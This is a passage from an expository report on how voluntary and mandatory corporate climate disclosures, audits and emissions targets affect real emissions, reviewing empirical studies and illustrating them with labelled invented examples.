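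Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, which let Duflo and colleagues compare the same firms under different incentives. These firms reported more truthfully in the reformed system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Higher fees alone did not make honesty profitable either, because doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while average pay rose by only 21,000.

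About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants in the reformed system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They also had the most to fear, since the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as having a plant's electricity cut off, for plants far above the limit.

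This is the strongest evidence here that better checking changes conduct as well as reports, because it traces the effect from the auditor's incentives to the pollution itself. But Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package and could not say how much each contributed. Randomly assigning auditors to plants without repeat measurements might have done much less, because a plant could still bribe its auditor. The existing penalties mattered too. In the five-quantity model, the reform raised *p*, the chance that somebody notices a breach, in a place where *L*, the loss that follows, was already large. An honest audit of a voluntary pledge might have much less effect if no regulator would act on it.

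The White House accord of 2026 asks each AI company to hire its own external auditor. In this respect it resembles Gujarat's old system.

### Promises that firms would not have chosen

None of these experiments randomly assigned large companies to make a public promise and then measured whether they kept it. Keeping their word cost Vanberg's students four euros, and the Los Angeles doctors had to keep theirs for 12 weeks. A climate target can cost billions and run for decades, long enough for the managers, the technology and the law to change.

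Assigning a disclosure or a promise at random removes selection, but it also brings in firms that would never have volunteered. Among the model's twelve invented firms, seven choose to promise when outsiders notice half of all breaches, and the promise changes what five of them do. Suppose a researcher made all twelve promise. A firm that has promised keeps its word if acting costs less than *b* + *pL*, which is 2 + 10 = 12, and every firm's cost is below 12. All twelve would act, and only two would have done so anyway. The researcher would find that promises changed what ten firms did, twice as many as when firms choose for themselves.

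If outsiders notice only one breach in ten, both methods give the same answer, two firms. So in this model, compulsory promises overstate the effect of voluntary ones only when checking is good enough to deter some firms from promising.

The Gujarat plants could not easily escape in this way, because the state could close a plant that failed to submit an audit. About 30% still submitted none in a typical year, but the reform did not significantly change that share. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and if audits had been voluntary, they would have had the strongest reason to drop out once the auditors became honest.

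## Voluntary carbon reports compared with measured emissions

American power companies offer an unusually clear test of voluntary reporting. The carbon dioxide from a power station depends almost entirely on the fuel it burns, and utilities must tell federal regulators how much electricity they generate from each fuel. Researchers can therefore calculate a utility's emissions without relying on its voluntary reports.

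Kim and Lyon's *Strategic environmental disclosure* compares the measured emissions of 98 investor-owned utilities from 1995 to 2003 with what the companies entered in the Department of Energy's voluntary registry. Lyon later presented the work to the Environmental Protection Agency, which included his slides in *Benefits of Environmental Information Disclosure* (2011).

### How a rising total became a reported cut

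Congress created the registry in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, and the department gave companies wide choice over what to report and how to measure it. A company could report on its whole business or only on projects it picked. It could measure a reduction against its past emissions or against a hypothetical figure for what it would otherwise have emitted. A company using past emissions could choose any year from 1987 to 1990 or an average of those years, according to Grist, an environmental news site.

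The table shows what an invented utility could do under these rules, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

| Plant | Before | After | Registry entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal plant, upgraded | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 reduction |
| Older coal plant, now run for longer hours | 5.0 | 6.5 | None |
| New gas plant | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 reduction, since a coal plant would have emitted 3.0 |
| Whole company | 10.0 | 13.0 | 1.5 reduction |

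Both entries are true, and the company's emissions have risen by 30%.

Real utilities did much the same, which is how the participants could report cuts while their emissions rose and other utilities' emissions fell. In an earlier version of the study, which Grist described, 323 of 550 registry reports came from companies whose emissions had increased. The other 227 came from companies whose emissions had not, so a report was a poor guide to a company's record, though not always misleading. Figures from NRDC, an environmental campaign group, show a similar pattern across the industry. By 1999, a hundred power companies had reported reductions from more than 450 projects, but the industry's carbon dioxide emissions were 20.3% above their 1990 level.

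The utilities that joined the registry were larger and tended to have higher carbon intensity (emissions per unit of electricity), so their emissions might have risen even if they hadn't joined. Kim and Lyon therefore matched participants with non-participants that looked equally likely to join, and compared how their carbon intensity changed. They found that participation had no significant effect on carbon intensity.

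Matching can't account for things researchers don't observe, such as how much a chief executive cares about the climate. Kim and Lyon pointed out that if managers who cared more were more likely both to join the registry and to cut emissions, their method would exaggerate the registry's benefits. They still found no benefit, which makes the result more convincing. But only 25 companies joined or left during the period, 22 of them in the final year, so there is little evidence of what companies did after joining.

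Utilities joined because the department promised them recognition from customers, shareholders and officials, and because they hoped for "early reduction credits", which could have become valuable if Congress had later limited emissions. They were less likely to join in states that already required them to use renewable energy, where they had less regulation left to prevent. They were also less likely to join where environmental groups were strong. One such group, the Sierra Club, had called the programme greenwash. The utilities' reluctance there fits Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which some firms say nothing because they could be punished for a half-truth.

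In 2006 the department began to require company-wide reporting, reasoning that nobody can judge the significance of a reduction without knowing the company's total emissions. The Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, had argued that even reports meant to earn credits need not cover the whole company. In 2025 the department proposed to rescind its rules on reporting, certification and independent verification. Lewis (2025) supported the proposal in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*, on behalf of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

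### The investors' questionnaire

CDP has far more participants than the registry had, and its questionnaire covers more. Besides emissions, it includes a company's climate strategy and the risks and opportunities the company sees. CDP collects the answers on behalf of institutional investors, such as pension funds, that sign up as supporters.

In *Voluntary disclosures of emissions by US firms*, Stanny (2013) examined S&P 500 companies' responses to requests for emissions data from 2006 to 2008 and found that many replied without stating how much they emitted or how they had calculated it. Studies that count every reply as disclosure therefore group detailed replies with nearly empty ones.

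The largest study, Cohen, Kadach and Ormazabal's *Institutional Investors, Climate Disclosure, and Carbon Emissions*, followed more than 7,000 listed firms in 51 countries from 2003 to 2020. Firms that disclosed to CDP went on to have lower emissions, and this result held when the researchers matched firms around the time they began disclosing. Firms were more likely to disclose when CDP's supporters owned more of their shares. Investors also seemed to use the disclosures. After the heaviest emitters disclosed, investors were more likely to press them for changes, and CDP's supporters held fewer of their shares.

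A company that has decided to close its coal plants has a good reason to start answering CDP's questions, and matching companies on size or industry doesn't account for that decision. Cohen and colleagues had stronger evidence that investors cause firms to disclose, because they could use changes in share ownership that the firms probably did not cause. They had no equally good way to isolate the effect of disclosure on emissions.

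Matisoff (2011), in *Which Type of Sunlight is the Best Disinfectant*, used data on individual power plants to compare CDP with state laws that made companies report their carbon emissions. Plants whose owners took part in CDP reduced their carbon intensity relative to a matched group. The state laws had no such effect, and neither CDP nor the laws changed total emissions.

It seems odd that a voluntary questionnaire would outperform a law. Matisoff suggested that presentation might matter, since CDP kept a searchable archive, while anyone who wanted the state figures had to ask state energy offices and might get incomplete or old data. Gathering the figures might also show managers where they waste fuel, a benefit a firm could get without publishing anything. Selection could produce the same pattern, because the state laws applied to every large emitter, while firms chose whether to take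 part in CDP. Matisoff concluded that taking part in CDP reflected changes managers had made, which is a weaker claim than saying that CDP caused them.

The firms that volunteer also differ by industry. *Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?* sorted S&P 500 firms by how far they went beyond basic answers. It found that emissions rose at firms without an outside audit. It also found that companies in consumer-oriented sectors took part at high rates whatever their carbon footprint, which it called "cheap talk". In carbon-heavy sectors, firms that were already efficient used CDP to show regulators that they were ahead. An average across all these companies therefore depends heavily on which industries are in the sample.

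### When a customer asks

A supplier may find it harder to ignore a large customer than a shareholder. Since 2007, companies have been able to pay CDP to survey their suppliers. CDP asks each supplier for its total emissions, the share from each customer's orders, and the emissions from individual products. Suppliers can refuse, but customers may write the request into contracts or offer contract extensions or cheaper finance to those that respond.

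In a preliminary paper, *The Effect of Customer Demand for Carbon Disclosures Along Supply Chains*, Deng studied listed suppliers for five years before and after a customer joined. These suppliers cut their direct emissions by 6.9% to 8% compared with similar suppliers whose customers never joined. Deng built the comparison group in two ways, comparing 2,161 suppliers with 7,157 others in one and 1,431 with 1,209 in the other. The reduction was larger where customers used the answers in their decisions, where suppliers had little bargaining power, and where the supplier's home country had stricter environmental rules.

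This design reduces selection bias because the customer, not the supplier, decides when to join. But it doesn't eliminate the bias, since a customer that joins CDP's programme may also be pressing its suppliers in other ways to cut emissions. Deng therefore measured the effect of a powerful buyer's interest in emissions, which included disclosure.

The emissions figures are also somewhat uncertain. They come from Trucost, a data company that estimates emissions for firms that don't report them. When a supplier starts to report, its figure might change from Trucost's estimate to its own number, and that switch could account for part of the measured fall. CDP also does not verify the answers.

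### Why the studies disagree

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Whether voluntary GHG disclosure could help improve subsequent GHG performance*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Cohen and colleagues. They found that improvements in the quality of firms' disclosure were followed by worse carbon performance in developed economies, but found no relationship in developing economies. When they replaced CDP's performance data with figures that companies had published elsewhere, they found no relationship in either group. They concluded that firms in developed economies disclose more to mask a worsening record, and that companies had embellished the figures published outside CDP.

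That may be right, but more honest reporting could produce the same pattern. A company might report 100,000 tonnes from two factories and leave out a third, which emits 40,000. If it cuts its true total from 140,000 to 130,000 tonnes the next year and reports on all three, its published emissions rise by 30% even though its actual emissions fall by 7%. A researcher who relied on the published figures would wrongly conclude that better disclosure had covered up worse performance. A company might also disclose more because it is about to expand and expects questions.

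Some of the other disagreements arise because some studies measure total emissions and others measure intensity, which is emissions per unit of output or revenue. A growing company can improve its intensity without cutting its total. Intensity is arguably the fairer test of management, because managers shouldn't get credit when a recession lowers emissions, but the effect on the climate depends only on the total.

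The studies also define disclosure differently. Cohen and colleagues studied firms that began to answer CDP, Li and colleagues studied firms whose answers improved, and Deng studied firms that a customer had asked to disclose. These three events could easily have different effects.

The utility study has the best measurements, and it found no benefit. It is also the oldest, and it covers a registry with very loose rules and no investors or customers requesting the information. Later results are more favourable where someone with power over the firm asked for the information, which could reflect a real difference between the programmes. But it is harder in these studies to separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of plans that firms already had.

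### When the law requires the report

When the law requires reporting, firms do not choose whether to disclose their emissions. Since 2010 the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year to report to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes the figures on an interactive map. The programme does not limit how much facilities can emit.

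Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, used difference-in-differences to compare power plants subject to mandatory disclosure with other plants from 2004 to 2018, about 2,000 plants in all. Plants subject to disclosure reduced their emissions per unit of electricity by 7% relative to the others, with estimates from other versions of the analysis ranging from 4% to 10%. The reduction was about 10% at plants owned by listed companies, which suggests that shareholders influenced the result. The government had already published emissions data for power plants roughly every two years, in a form that was harder to use, so the study estimates the effect of making the figures prominent rather than of revealing them for the first time.

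Many covered plants improved by switching from coal or oil to gas, and gas became much cheaper than coal during these years. Yang and colleagues replied that cheap gas can't explain why coal plants just above the reporting threshold would switch more often than those just below it. That is a good argument, but their main comparison included plants of every size. The largest coal plants may have had more to gain from cheap gas than the small plants exempt from the rule.

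Companies that owned both covered and uncovered plants lowered emission rates at the covered plants and raised them at the others, by between 25% and 56%. Yang and colleagues took this as evidence that firms found disclosure costly and moved emissions to where fewer people would look.

Uncovered plants are usually small, so even a large percentage increase in their emissions may add few tonnes. Suppose a company has four covered plants that each emit 1 million tonnes and one uncovered plant that emits 20,000. If output stays the same, a 7% cut at the covered plants saves 280,000 tonnes, and a 56% increase at the uncovered plant adds 11,200, which cancels 4% of the gain. The shift would matter more for a company with many small plants, or one that could move production abroad.

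In *Under Pressure*, Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues (2022) looked for such shifts by studying the worldwide emissions of firms affected by the same American programme. From 2007 to 2016, these firms improved their carbon intensity more than unaffected firms did, but their total emissions did not fall by as much. Bauckloh and colleagues concluded that compulsory reporting helps but cannot meet national climate goals on its own.

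The British rule of 2013, which required companies to report their total emissions in annual reports, allows a better measurement. Many of these companies already had to measure emissions at individual sites for the European Union's carbon market, where outside verifiers check the figures. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) traced each site to its owner and estimated that emissions fell by 8%, using verified data collected in the same way before and after the rule. The companies' gross margins did not change significantly. Companies with more sites, more industries and a larger share of their emissions abroad tended to cut less.

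Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, studied the same rule and found a fall of about 16%. Downar and colleagues point out that they relied on companies' voluntary answers to CDP and on commercial estimates. The difference of 8 percentage points is a warning about how much a result can depend on who supplied the data.

Bauckloh and colleagues criticised the British research because companies there already paid a price for carbon, making it hard to isolate the effect of reporting. Downar and colleagues compared British companies with others in the same European carbon market, which reduces this problem, but British power producers also paid charges of their own. The verified data cover only European sites, so the study could not rule out that firms shifted emissions to other continents. It also included only 24 British firms, by Bauckloh and colleagues' count.

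### Learning that the rivals are cleaner

More than two-thirds of the British firms in Downar and colleagues' sample were already taking part in CDP. If voluntary disclosure had already had the full effect that disclosure can have, the law should have changed little for these firms.

Grewal studied firms of this kind in *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting*. British companies that had voluntarily published their emissions cut their emissions by 11.8% after the rule took effect, relative to voluntary disclosers outside Britain. Their emissions intensity fell by 11.7%. Grewal got similar results from a comparison with private British companies, which the rule did not cover. Grewal also looked separately at companies that had already put the figures in their annual reports, and moving the figures there did not seem to explain the fall.

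These companies had already reported voluntarily, but now rivals that had not done so had to report too. A company that had ranked second among five volunteers could fall to fifth out of ten if three of the five new reporters were cleaner. Grewal found that companies whose ranking worsened made larger emissions cuts afterwards, especially if they saw their emissions as a risk to their reputation.

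Some of the British firms that did not report were cleaner than those that volunteered, as were the utilities that stayed out of the American registry. This is evidence against the theory of unravelling, which predicts that silent firms have the most to hide. Perhaps clean firms saw no need to report, or didn't think it worth the effort. A ranking that includes only volunteers can therefore make a mediocre company look like a leader, perhaps even to its own managers.

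Benchmarking probably does not account for the whole 11.8%. Grewal also found larger cuts in high-emission industries, particularly among companies that worried about regulation. These firms may have taken the reporting rule as a sign that a carbon tax was coming. A voluntary programme would not send that signal, and could even suggest that the government had decided against a tax. The companies also reported their own emissions, although Grewal checked whether changes in reporting methods could explain the results.

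Competition can also work less visibly. Grewal describes research by Tomar on large American facilities, which reduced emissions after they had to report them. Tomar found that the facilities used their peers' figures to find ways to save energy. Such comparisons are hard to make when only a few peers publish, or when each picks its own projects and base year.

### What the reports leave out

The completeness of the information matters as much as whether the law requires it. The American programme was compulsory, but it covered only large facilities in one country, and some firms let emissions rise at plants it did not cover. The voluntary registry left a much larger gap because companies chose which emissions to report. An AI company does something similar if it publishes safety tests for the models it sells but not for those it uses internally.

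Carbon accountants divide a company's emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 is what the company emits directly, for example from its own furnaces. Scope 2 is what is emitted to generate the energy it buys, and Scope 3 is everything else emitted in its supply chain and through the use of its products. A factory that shuts down its own generator and buys electricity instead lowers its Scope 1 emissions and raises its Scope 2. The British rule required companies to report both, so readers could see such a switch. Downar and colleagues measured only Scope 1, so part of the 8% reduction they found could come from companies switching to bought energy.

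The British rule did not require companies to report Scope 3 emissions, which are usually much larger than Scopes 1 and 2 combined. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites a 2021 CDP estimate that they average 11.4 times as much. Under such a rule, a manufacturer can reduce its reported emissions by paying another firm to do its most polluting work. Deng found that companies in CDP's supplier programme became more likely to publish emissions from their supply chains and based more of these figures on data from suppliers. This would make outsourced emissions easier to see if the suppliers' unverified answers are accurate.

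## Corporate climate targets and what happened when they fell due

Among 1,972 large companies, most of them in high-emission industries, the number with a long-term net-zero commitment rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024 (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026, *Corporate net zero targets*). Most of these commitments run to 2050, so nobody can yet check whether companies kept them. Researchers have instead studied what companies did in the first few years after making a commitment, and what happened to older targets that ended in 2020.

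### How a target is built

A company setting an emissions target chooses a base year, an end date, which emissions to include, and whether to limit total emissions or emissions intensity. The drug company Pfizer promised to cut its total Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 20% between 2012 and 2020. Abbott Laboratories, which makes medical products, promised to cut its emissions intensity by 40% between 2010 and 2020. A company with an intensity target like Abbott's could double its sales, emit 20% more than in the base year (0.6 × 2 = 1.2), and still meet the target. If it measures intensity per dollar of revenue, it can also lower its intensity by raising prices.

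The choice of base year can make a target much easier to meet. Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021), in *Firm Commitments*, compared emissions in the base year with those in the two years before and the two years after. They included only targets that companies set after learning all five figures. Emissions tended to be highest in the base year, especially at heavy emitters. A company that usually emits 90,000 tonnes but once emitted 100,000 can choose the higher year as its base and promise a 10% cut that it has already made.

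Later end dates can also make bigger promises less demanding. The average target in Bolton and Kacperczyk's data rose from a cut of 18.5% in 2011 to 30.5% in 2019. But the time companies gave themselves grew from about 5 years to more than 11, so they were promising smaller cuts per year.

For Scope 2, the result also depends on the accounting method. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the local grid, while market-based accounting uses the electricity a company has contracted to buy, including renewable energy certificates. Tonello's *Emission Impossible* presents research by the Conference Board, a business research group, showing that median Scope 2 emissions among S&P 500 companies fell by about 39% from 2021 to 2025 on the location-based measure and 59% on the market-based one. Nvidia and T-Mobile reported zero market-based emissions in 2025, although their location-based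 emissions were substantial.

### What the Science Based Targets initiative checks

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) checks companies' targets against climate science. CDP, the UN Global Compact, the World Resources Institute and the conservation group WWF set it up. A company signs a letter promising to set a target, then has 24 months to submit one. According to Kacperczyk's *Decarbonization Commitments*, SBTi converts companies' differently worded targets into a common form and compares them with the share of the world's remaining carbon budget allotted to each sector. If the target passes, SBTi validates and publishes it.

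Validation therefore shows that a company's target is ambitious enough, but the company could still miss it. SBTi recently revised its net-zero standard to expect more planning and progress tracking from companies while giving them more flexibility. Strict standards can drive away the companies whose emissions matter most. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shell and some other oil companies left SBTi's expert advisory group because they rejected standards that ruled out new fossil fuel exploration.

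### Whether emissions fall after a promise

Bolton and Kacperczyk combined targets from CDP and SBTi with emissions data for 17,385 listed companies in 66 countries from 2011 to 2019. Of these companies, 1,957 had declared a target to CDP and 455 had made a commitment through SBTi. The researchers compared each committing company with one of similar market value in the same industry. Emissions fell more at the committing companies in the short run, but three years out the effect was very weak and, if anything, towards slightly higher emissions. Intensity targets had no significant effect on emissions intensity.

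In a raw comparison, companies with targets emitted more than those without, partly because they were larger. After adjusting for size, industry and other characteristics, Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies with lower emissions were more likely to set targets. Within the same company over time, an increase of one standard deviation in Scope 1 emissions was associated with a 25% lower likelihood of having a CDP target. Companies tended to set targets when their emissions were already relatively low, which makes it harder to attribute later cuts to the targets.

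The effect on total corporate emissions looks small. Bolton and Kacperczyk compared yearly growth in commitments with yearly growth in the total emissions of the listed companies they tracked, and found a slightly negative relationship that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kacperczyk later extended the comparison to 2024 and found a positive correlation of 0.32, meaning that emissions tended to grow faster in years when commitments did. Yearly totals also rise and fall with the economy, so these correlations are weak evidence either way. The published version of *Firm Commitments* (2025) still concludes that the campaigns for targets attracted "the willing" but met more resistance from the companies that most needed to cut emissions.

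Dietz and Hastreiter tried harder to remove selection effects by matching companies that adopted net-zero targets with others that had similar emissions, size, region, sector and quality of climate management. After adoption, emissions were generally a little lower than at the matched companies, but the estimates were also consistent with no effect. Adopters improved at the more demanding parts of climate management. These improvements often began before the announcement, which suggests that the target was one step in a plan already under way. The emissions data end in 2023, too early to rule out larger cuts later.

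Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Green Pledges*, reported larger reductions among American companies. Five years after a pledge, emissions were about 14% lower than at companies that had made none. They argue that a pledge reveals what a company already plans to do, and do not claim that the pledges caused the difference. They also found that American companies making pledges were dirtier than their industry peers, the opposite of Bolton and Kacperczyk's finding. Dietz and Hastreiter likewise found that companies with higher total emissions were more likely than others in their sector to adopt net-zero targets. Which companies volunteer therefore seems to depend on the country, the period and the kind of promise.

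Companies can also lower their emissions by selling polluting assets. Bauer and colleagues cite research by Berg and others showing that firms reporting to CDP often did this. The seller can meet its target while the assets continue to pollute under a new owner.

### Cuts that policy would have caused anyway

Aldy and colleagues explain why it is hard to separate voluntary cuts from cuts caused by policy. Invented numbers can illustrate their argument. A company emits 100 units if it makes no effort to cut emissions. The cost of eliminating each unit is spread evenly from almost nothing to $200, so 30% of the possible cuts cost less than $60.

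The company would make those 30 cuts if it faced a carbon price of $60. It would also make them if it had a voluntary motive worth $60 per unit, such as a better reputation with customers. The table shows how this motive interacts with different policies.

| Situation | Units emitted | Cuts that would not happen without the voluntary motive |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price of $60, no voluntary motive | 70 | 0 |
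| Voluntary motive, no policy | 70 | 30 |
| Voluntary motive, plus a regulation that forces 30 cuts | 49 | 21 |
| Voluntary motive, plus a subsidy that halves the cost of cuts | 40 | 60 |

A researcher who compared only the first two companies' emissions would conclude that voluntary action achieved nothing, even though it produced all of the second company's cuts.

In the third row, the regulation forces cuts chosen at random, regardless of cost. The company then voluntarily makes 30% of the remaining 70 cuts, which is 21. If it had promised to halve its emissions, it would report success, even though the law caused most of the reduction. In the last row, the voluntary motive alone would produce only 30 cuts and the subsidy alone would produce none, so it makes little sense to credit all 60 to either one.

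Aldy and colleagues found real companies in similar positions. Many of the targets in their database mirrored government goals, and some companies set the carbon price they use in planning to match an existing carbon tax or carbon market price. A researcher therefore needs to know which policies apply to each of a company's sites, as well as what the company promised.

### Targets that ended in 2020

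*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) used CDP data to trace targets that ended in 2020. It included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of a company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions. This left 1,041 companies, whose direct emissions made up about 5% of the world total. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

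The researchers classified each target by the company's last report on it:

- **Achieved:** the company reported full progress or marked the target as achieved.
- **Failed:** the company was still reporting on the target in 2021 and had not met it.
- **Disappeared:** the company stopped reporting on the target before 2021 without having met it. The researchers excluded companies that had stopped answering CDP altogether.

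| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

Companies with several targets counted as failures if any target failed, but a company that achieved one target and let another disappear counted as a success. The table therefore leaves out some disappearances.

Some companies whose targets disappeared seem to have quietly dropped them because they expected to miss, while others replaced them with more ambitious targets and later dates. For the disappeared targets that were absolute, the researchers could calculate the outcome from the companies' disclosed emissions, and 63.2% would have been missed. If the same share applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 202 more would have failed, raising the failure rate from 8.5% to about 28%. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only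 15% happened in 2020. In the energy sector, only two companies officially failed, but 39% had targets that disappeared.

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those companies acknowledged the miss. Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all twelve announced success. The media covered 48 of the companies that met their targets and three that missed them: FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. All three had already acknowledged the miss in their own reports.

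The researchers then looked for penalties and found no significant fall in share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings for companies that missed their targets, and no significant rise in environmental proposals from their shareholders. The one exception was a lower environmental score from the ratings firm MSCI for companies that had missed unambitious targets. With only 88 failures, the tests could have missed a small penalty. By contrast, when companies had first announced their 2020 targets, their media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved significantly.

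Publicity may have hurt FedEx and Kraft Heinz, whose missed climate targets made headlines. Around the time of the articles, their share prices fell by 4.2% and 5.8% relative to what market movements would predict, and both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are too few to show that the coverage caused any of this. But if it did, companies that admit missing a target risk a penalty that others can avoid by staying silent.

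### What the success rate hides

In the five-quantity model, *p* is the chance that somebody notices a broken promise. If outsiders notice only through the media, *p* was 3 in 88 for these targets, or about 0.03. With the earlier values for the firm's own benefit (*b* = 2) and the loss from exposure (*L* = 20), a promise would then change conduct only for firms whose cost of acting is between 2 and about 2.7. Yet 61% of the companies reported meeting their targets. Under the model, this would be because most of them had easy targets or would have made the cuts anyway.

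There is some evidence that the targets companies met were easy. Companies with 2020 targets had better environmental performance than others reporting to CDP, so they may have had less to do. Abbott had already cut intensity by 42% by 2018, two years before its 40% target fell due. Jiang and colleagues found that ambitious targets were no more likely to fail than modest ones. This makes it unlikely that companies failed because they aimed too high, but it doesn't show that the targets they met were hard.

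A group of companies can have a higher success rate than another group and still cut emissions less. Suppose ten companies promise to cut emissions by 30%. Six succeed and four manage only 20%, so the success rate is 60% and the average cut is 26%. Ten other companies promise a 10% cut and all achieve it, so their success rate is 100% but their average cut is only 10%.

Weak scrutiny might also raise the reported success rate. In countries that required environmental disclosure, 57% of companies achieved their targets, compared with 71% elsewhere, mainly because more targets disappeared where disclosure was required. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer dropping a target to missing it, or that reported successes may be less reliable where disclosure is voluntary. Because companies reported their own progress, the researchers can't settle this, but they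 did confirm that companies that missed their targets cut emissions less than those that met them.

### How investors respond to an announcement

Share prices can move within a day of a climate pledge, long before anyone knows whether the company will keep it. Bauer and colleagues used a large language model to search 44,605 news articles about American companies from 2005 to 2023 for new, concrete commitments to cut emissions. Share prices rose by 0.14% to 0.34% on the day of a pledge, and rose most for a company's first pledge. For a company worth $50 billion, that is a gain of $70 million to $170 million.

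Pledges that were unambitious or gave no details of how the company would cut emissions had no significant effect on share prices. Price reactions tended to be strongest in industries with high emissions, such as utilities and chemicals, and the highest-emission sectors also made the largest cuts afterwards.

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, found the opposite reaction to 2,417 announcements by companies around the world. Share prices fell by an average of 0.235% over five trading days, relative to what market movements would predict. The fall was larger at companies with more credible disclosures, such as those whose emissions figures had outside assurance. Companies with larger falls also later reduced their emissions intensity more. The researchers interpret these results as a sign that investors expected credible targets to be expensive to meet.

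The studies used different countries, time windows and definitions. Jiang and colleagues looked for headlines that named a target year, whereas nearly nine in ten of the pledges Bauer and colleagues studied described investments in new technology. Investors may like a specific investment plan and dislike an expensive target, but neither study tested this directly. In both, the market reacted more to promises that seemed serious, so investors apparently did not dismiss all targets as empty.

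A fall in the share price gives managers a reason not to commit to a climate target, so Jiang and colleagues looked for other incentives. Among companies whose shares fell, only those that tied executives' pay to environmental and social goals significantly reduced their emissions intensity. This fits the idea that executives are more likely to keep a promise when their pay depends on it, though companies that already planned to cut emissions may also be more likely to adopt such pay schemes.

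### Targets under pressure in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target, according to the Conference Board figures that Tonello presents. But 58% of companies with a Scope 1 target had reported flat or rising Scope 1 emissions since 2021. The share was 40% for Scope 2 and 62% for Scope 3. These companies may still meet their targets, since one might be planning to close a large plant just before its deadline. The pandemic may also have kept emissions unusually low in 2021.

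Another way to judge progress is to compare how fast a company has cut emissions with the yearly rate its target implies. Kacperczyk reported that, by this measure, 72% of companies with pledges were behind schedule over ten years and 56% over three. Companies with faster-growing sales were more likely to fall behind.

In a Conference Board poll, only 24% of executives responsible for sustainability were confident about most of their company's targets. Respondents most often cited cost and competition for capital as reasons they might change or delay a target. Growing demand for AI has put further pressure on some technology companies' targets. Google's electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025, and Amazon's Scope 2 emissions rose by 34%.

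Even so, few companies have abandoned net zero altogether. Straub and colleagues found in September 2025 that 1,245 of the 1,987 large listed companies they track had a net-zero or similar target, up from 417 in December 2020. The number of American companies with one rose from 279 to 304 in a year, despite political opposition. BP, Shell and Equinor had weakened near-term targets for emissions or clean energy, but Straub and colleagues concluded that such rollbacks were still the exception.

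This differs from the frequent revisions that Aldy and colleagues found because the two groups counted different things. A company that weakens its 2030 target but keeps its 2050 target still counts as having a net-zero target. Only 7% of the companies with net-zero targets met Straub and colleagues' minimum criteria, such as setting interim targets and reporting progress regularly. A company can easily keep a long-term target that requires little in the meantime.

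### The retreat of the finance alliances

Banks and asset managers also made net-zero promises, often through alliances. The Net Zero Banking Alliance, set up in 2021, aimed to bring members' lending and investment into line with net zero. By September 2025, HSBC, Barclays and a dozen North American banks had left. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a similar group for investment firms, paused operations in January 2025.

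Alliances like these may be fragile because members influence one another. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that a company was more likely to commit when more of its industry had already done so. Kacperczyk warned that members could also follow one another out, and that a finance alliance could unravel if its leading members left.

The departures matter less if membership never changed how banks lent. Bauer and colleagues summarise a study by Sastry and others of banks that made net-zero commitments. Emissions associated with these banks' loan portfolios fell, but the banks did not reduce the supply of credit to high-emission sectors or increase their financing of renewable energy projects.

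A bank's portfolio can look cleaner even when its polluting borrowers receive as much money as before. Suppose a bank lends $10 billion to coal companies and $10 billion to software companies. If it doubles its software lending and leaves its coal lending unchanged, coal falls from half of the portfolio to a third.

Kacperczyk presented evidence of a stronger effect among companies that had borrowed from the 22 banks in his sample with SBTi commitments. After their banks committed, these companies reduced their debt, investment and total assets and held more cash and other liquid assets, as companies tend to do when credit becomes harder to obtain. They also became more profitable relative to their assets, perhaps because they cut their least profitable projects. SBTi requires a bank to submit a target for validation, so these banks may have been more serious about their commitments than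 the average alliance member.

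## Industry codes and pledges, with and without outside monitoring

Companies also make promises as a group by signing a shared code or pledge. These programmes differ in who checks that members comply and what happens to those that don't.

| Programme | Who checks | Penalty for failing |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Members assess themselves | Expulsion, which the association had never used by 2000 |
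| UN Global Compact | Nobody verifies members' reports | Removal, but only for not reporting |
| Business Roundtable statement | Nobody | None |
| Principles for Responsible Investment | Members report on themselves | Removal, first used in 2020 |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside certifiers | Certification became compulsory |
| Self-reporting of violations to the US government | Government inspectors | Ordinary legal penalties |
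| Amazon Soy Moratorium | Satellites and auditors | Traders stop buying from the farm |

### A chemical industry code without penalties

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a code called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

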